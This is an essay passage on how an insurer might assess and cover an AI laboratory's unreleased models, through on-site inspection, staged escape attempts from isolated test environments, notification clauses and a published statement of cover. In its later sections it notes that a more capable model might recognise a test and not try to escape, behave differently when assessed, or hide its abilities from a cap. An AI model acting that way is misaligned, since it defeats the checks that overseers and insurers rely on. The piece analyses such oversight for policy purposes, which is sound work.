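| An employee misuses a model | Records of staff use and of the alerts it set off | A volunteer makes suspicious requests to see whether anybody notices | Someone outside the research team reviews the alerts |

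The evidence resembles what cyber insurers request, but this insurer, unlike Travelers, checks it before the policy begins.

The laboratory refuses to send any files, so two of the insurer's engineers spend three weeks in its offices. They read the records on the laboratory's machines and take away only their own conclusions. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission read the industry's private plant evaluations on similar terms. SSI already controls its offices tightly, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container, according to Wall Street Journal reporting in JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has said it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, a recent precedent for letting outsiders work inside a laboratory.

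If the engineers keep no documents, the insurer and the laboratory may later disagree about what the laboratory showed the engineers. The two parties could leave a sealed copy of the documents with an independent custodian, who would open it only after a claim. Software companies commonly deposit their code this way for the benefit of customers. But a claimant's lawyer might try to get the sealed copy.

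A secretive laboratory might not accept this arrangement. Nvidia brought billions of dollars and a large computer when it examined SSI, whereas the insurer charges a fee and offers to pay up to $200 million if something goes wrong. The assessment therefore depends on the investor demanding it or a law requiring it.

The staged escapes most closely resemble AIUC's attacks on working AI agents. People and existing models try to get out of an isolated copy of the test environment. If 300 attempts all fail, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts of that kind would succeed. If the laboratory runs 2,000 risky tests a year and a model tries to escape in 1 of every 500, there would be four attempts a year and at most about one escape every 25 years.

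The conditions work like cyber insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication. The insurer also requires the laboratory to report any escape within three days, and may suspend cover, as boiler insurers can.

The laboratory must then tell the insurer about changes. The closest precedent is the AI policy that covers only a "declared and scheduled" model, but that wording is meant for a model that stays the same. Sutskever described superintelligence to Patel as a mind that learns each job after deployment, as a new employee does. Globes reports speculation that SSI's model can alter its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while reading a document. A model that works like that could differ from the scheduled one within a day.

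A better clause would depend on measurements. The laboratory would run the same ability tests every month and notify the insurer if the scores passed an agreed level. It would also report any large increase in computing power. If ten times the computing power led to 20,000 risky tests a year, the earlier ceiling on escapes would rise from one every 25 years to one every two and a half, even if the models were no more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed something similar for the whole industry, with safeguards required before each step up in intelligence, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The insurer could suspend cover for the new model while it repeated its own tests.

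At the end, the insurer and the laboratory publish a short statement:

Insurer A covers Laboratory B until 30 June for up to $200 million of damage that the laboratory's unreleased models cause to outsiders' computers and data, whether through a test, a theft or a member of staff. The policy excludes injuries, deaths and released models. The insurer keeps $60 million of the risk. Its engineers spent three weeks at the laboratory's offices and ran their own tests. The insurer has not judged whether a more capable model would be safe.

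The certificate that British employers must display is a precedent for publishing the insurer and the dates, but not for the rest. The last sentence matters most, because without it B could present a policy covering its test environments as an endorsement of its superintelligence.

### What the insurer could not judge

The 300 failed escape attempts show how well the test environment holds people and models like those that took part. A much more capable model might find a route none of them thought of, so the 1 in 100 figure would not apply to it. It might also recognise that it was being tested and not try to escape.

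Developers also struggle to assess their models, despite having far better access than insurers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that understanding exactly what models can do "gets harder" as they become more capable, according to Formosa Deportiva. He added that OpenAI had to be willing to slow down where it lacked confidence in safety. After a three-week visit, an insurer's engineers are unlikely to understand a model better than the people who built it.

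Sutskever's comparison with nuclear safety does not hold for an insurer here. ANI's inspectors know how a reactor can fail, and the reactor doesn't behave differently because they are there. If an AI system is more capable than its assessors, they may not know how it can fail, and it may behave differently because they are assessing it.

The insurer would also need to know what counts as failure. Sutskever told Patel that developers should aim for an AI that cares about all sentient life. He accepted that if a sufficiently powerful system pursued such an aim single-mindedly, "we might not like the results". The laboratory might then say that the system was working as designed, so the policy would have to state in advance whether such a result was an accident, a question that better testing would not help answer.

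Sutskever thought it would help if somebody could cap the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how. An agreed cap would make the insurer's work easier, because checking that a model stays below a limit is simpler than judging whether a model above the limit is safe. The check would still fail if a model could hide its abilities.

### What a refusal would show

An insurer that declines to cover the laboratory may have found something dangerous, but it may also lack capacity, distrust the whole industry, or have failed to get the access it wanted. How much an outsider should infer from a refusal depends on how often insurers also refuse careful laboratories.

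Suppose that half of all laboratories with no released product are dangerous and that insurers refuse to cover 90 per cent of those. If insurers also refuse 60 per cent of the careful ones, because they are short of money or nervous about AI, a refusal raises the chance that a laboratory is dangerous only from 50 to 60 per cent. If they refuse 10 per cent of the careful ones, a refusal raises the chance to 90 per cent. The present market is probably closer to the first case, since insurers offered even OpenAI only about $300 million of cover.

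An insurer's refusal to cover a laboratory would be more informative after three weeks in the laboratory's offices than after a telephone call, and more informative still if the reason was that the laboratory would not isolate its tests. The public would seldom hear about such refusals. Other insurers may find out, since they often ask applicants whether another company has turned them down, but the confidentiality agreement would normally keep the insurer's engineers from explaining their reasons to anyone else.

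The agreement could let the insurer publish one of four reasons for not issuing a policy: price, capacity, lack of access, or a safety condition that the laboratory rejected. The laboratory would have to accept that clause before the insurer's engineers arrived, without knowing what they would find. If it expected a bad result, it could choose not to apply, unless its investors or the law required it to have cover.
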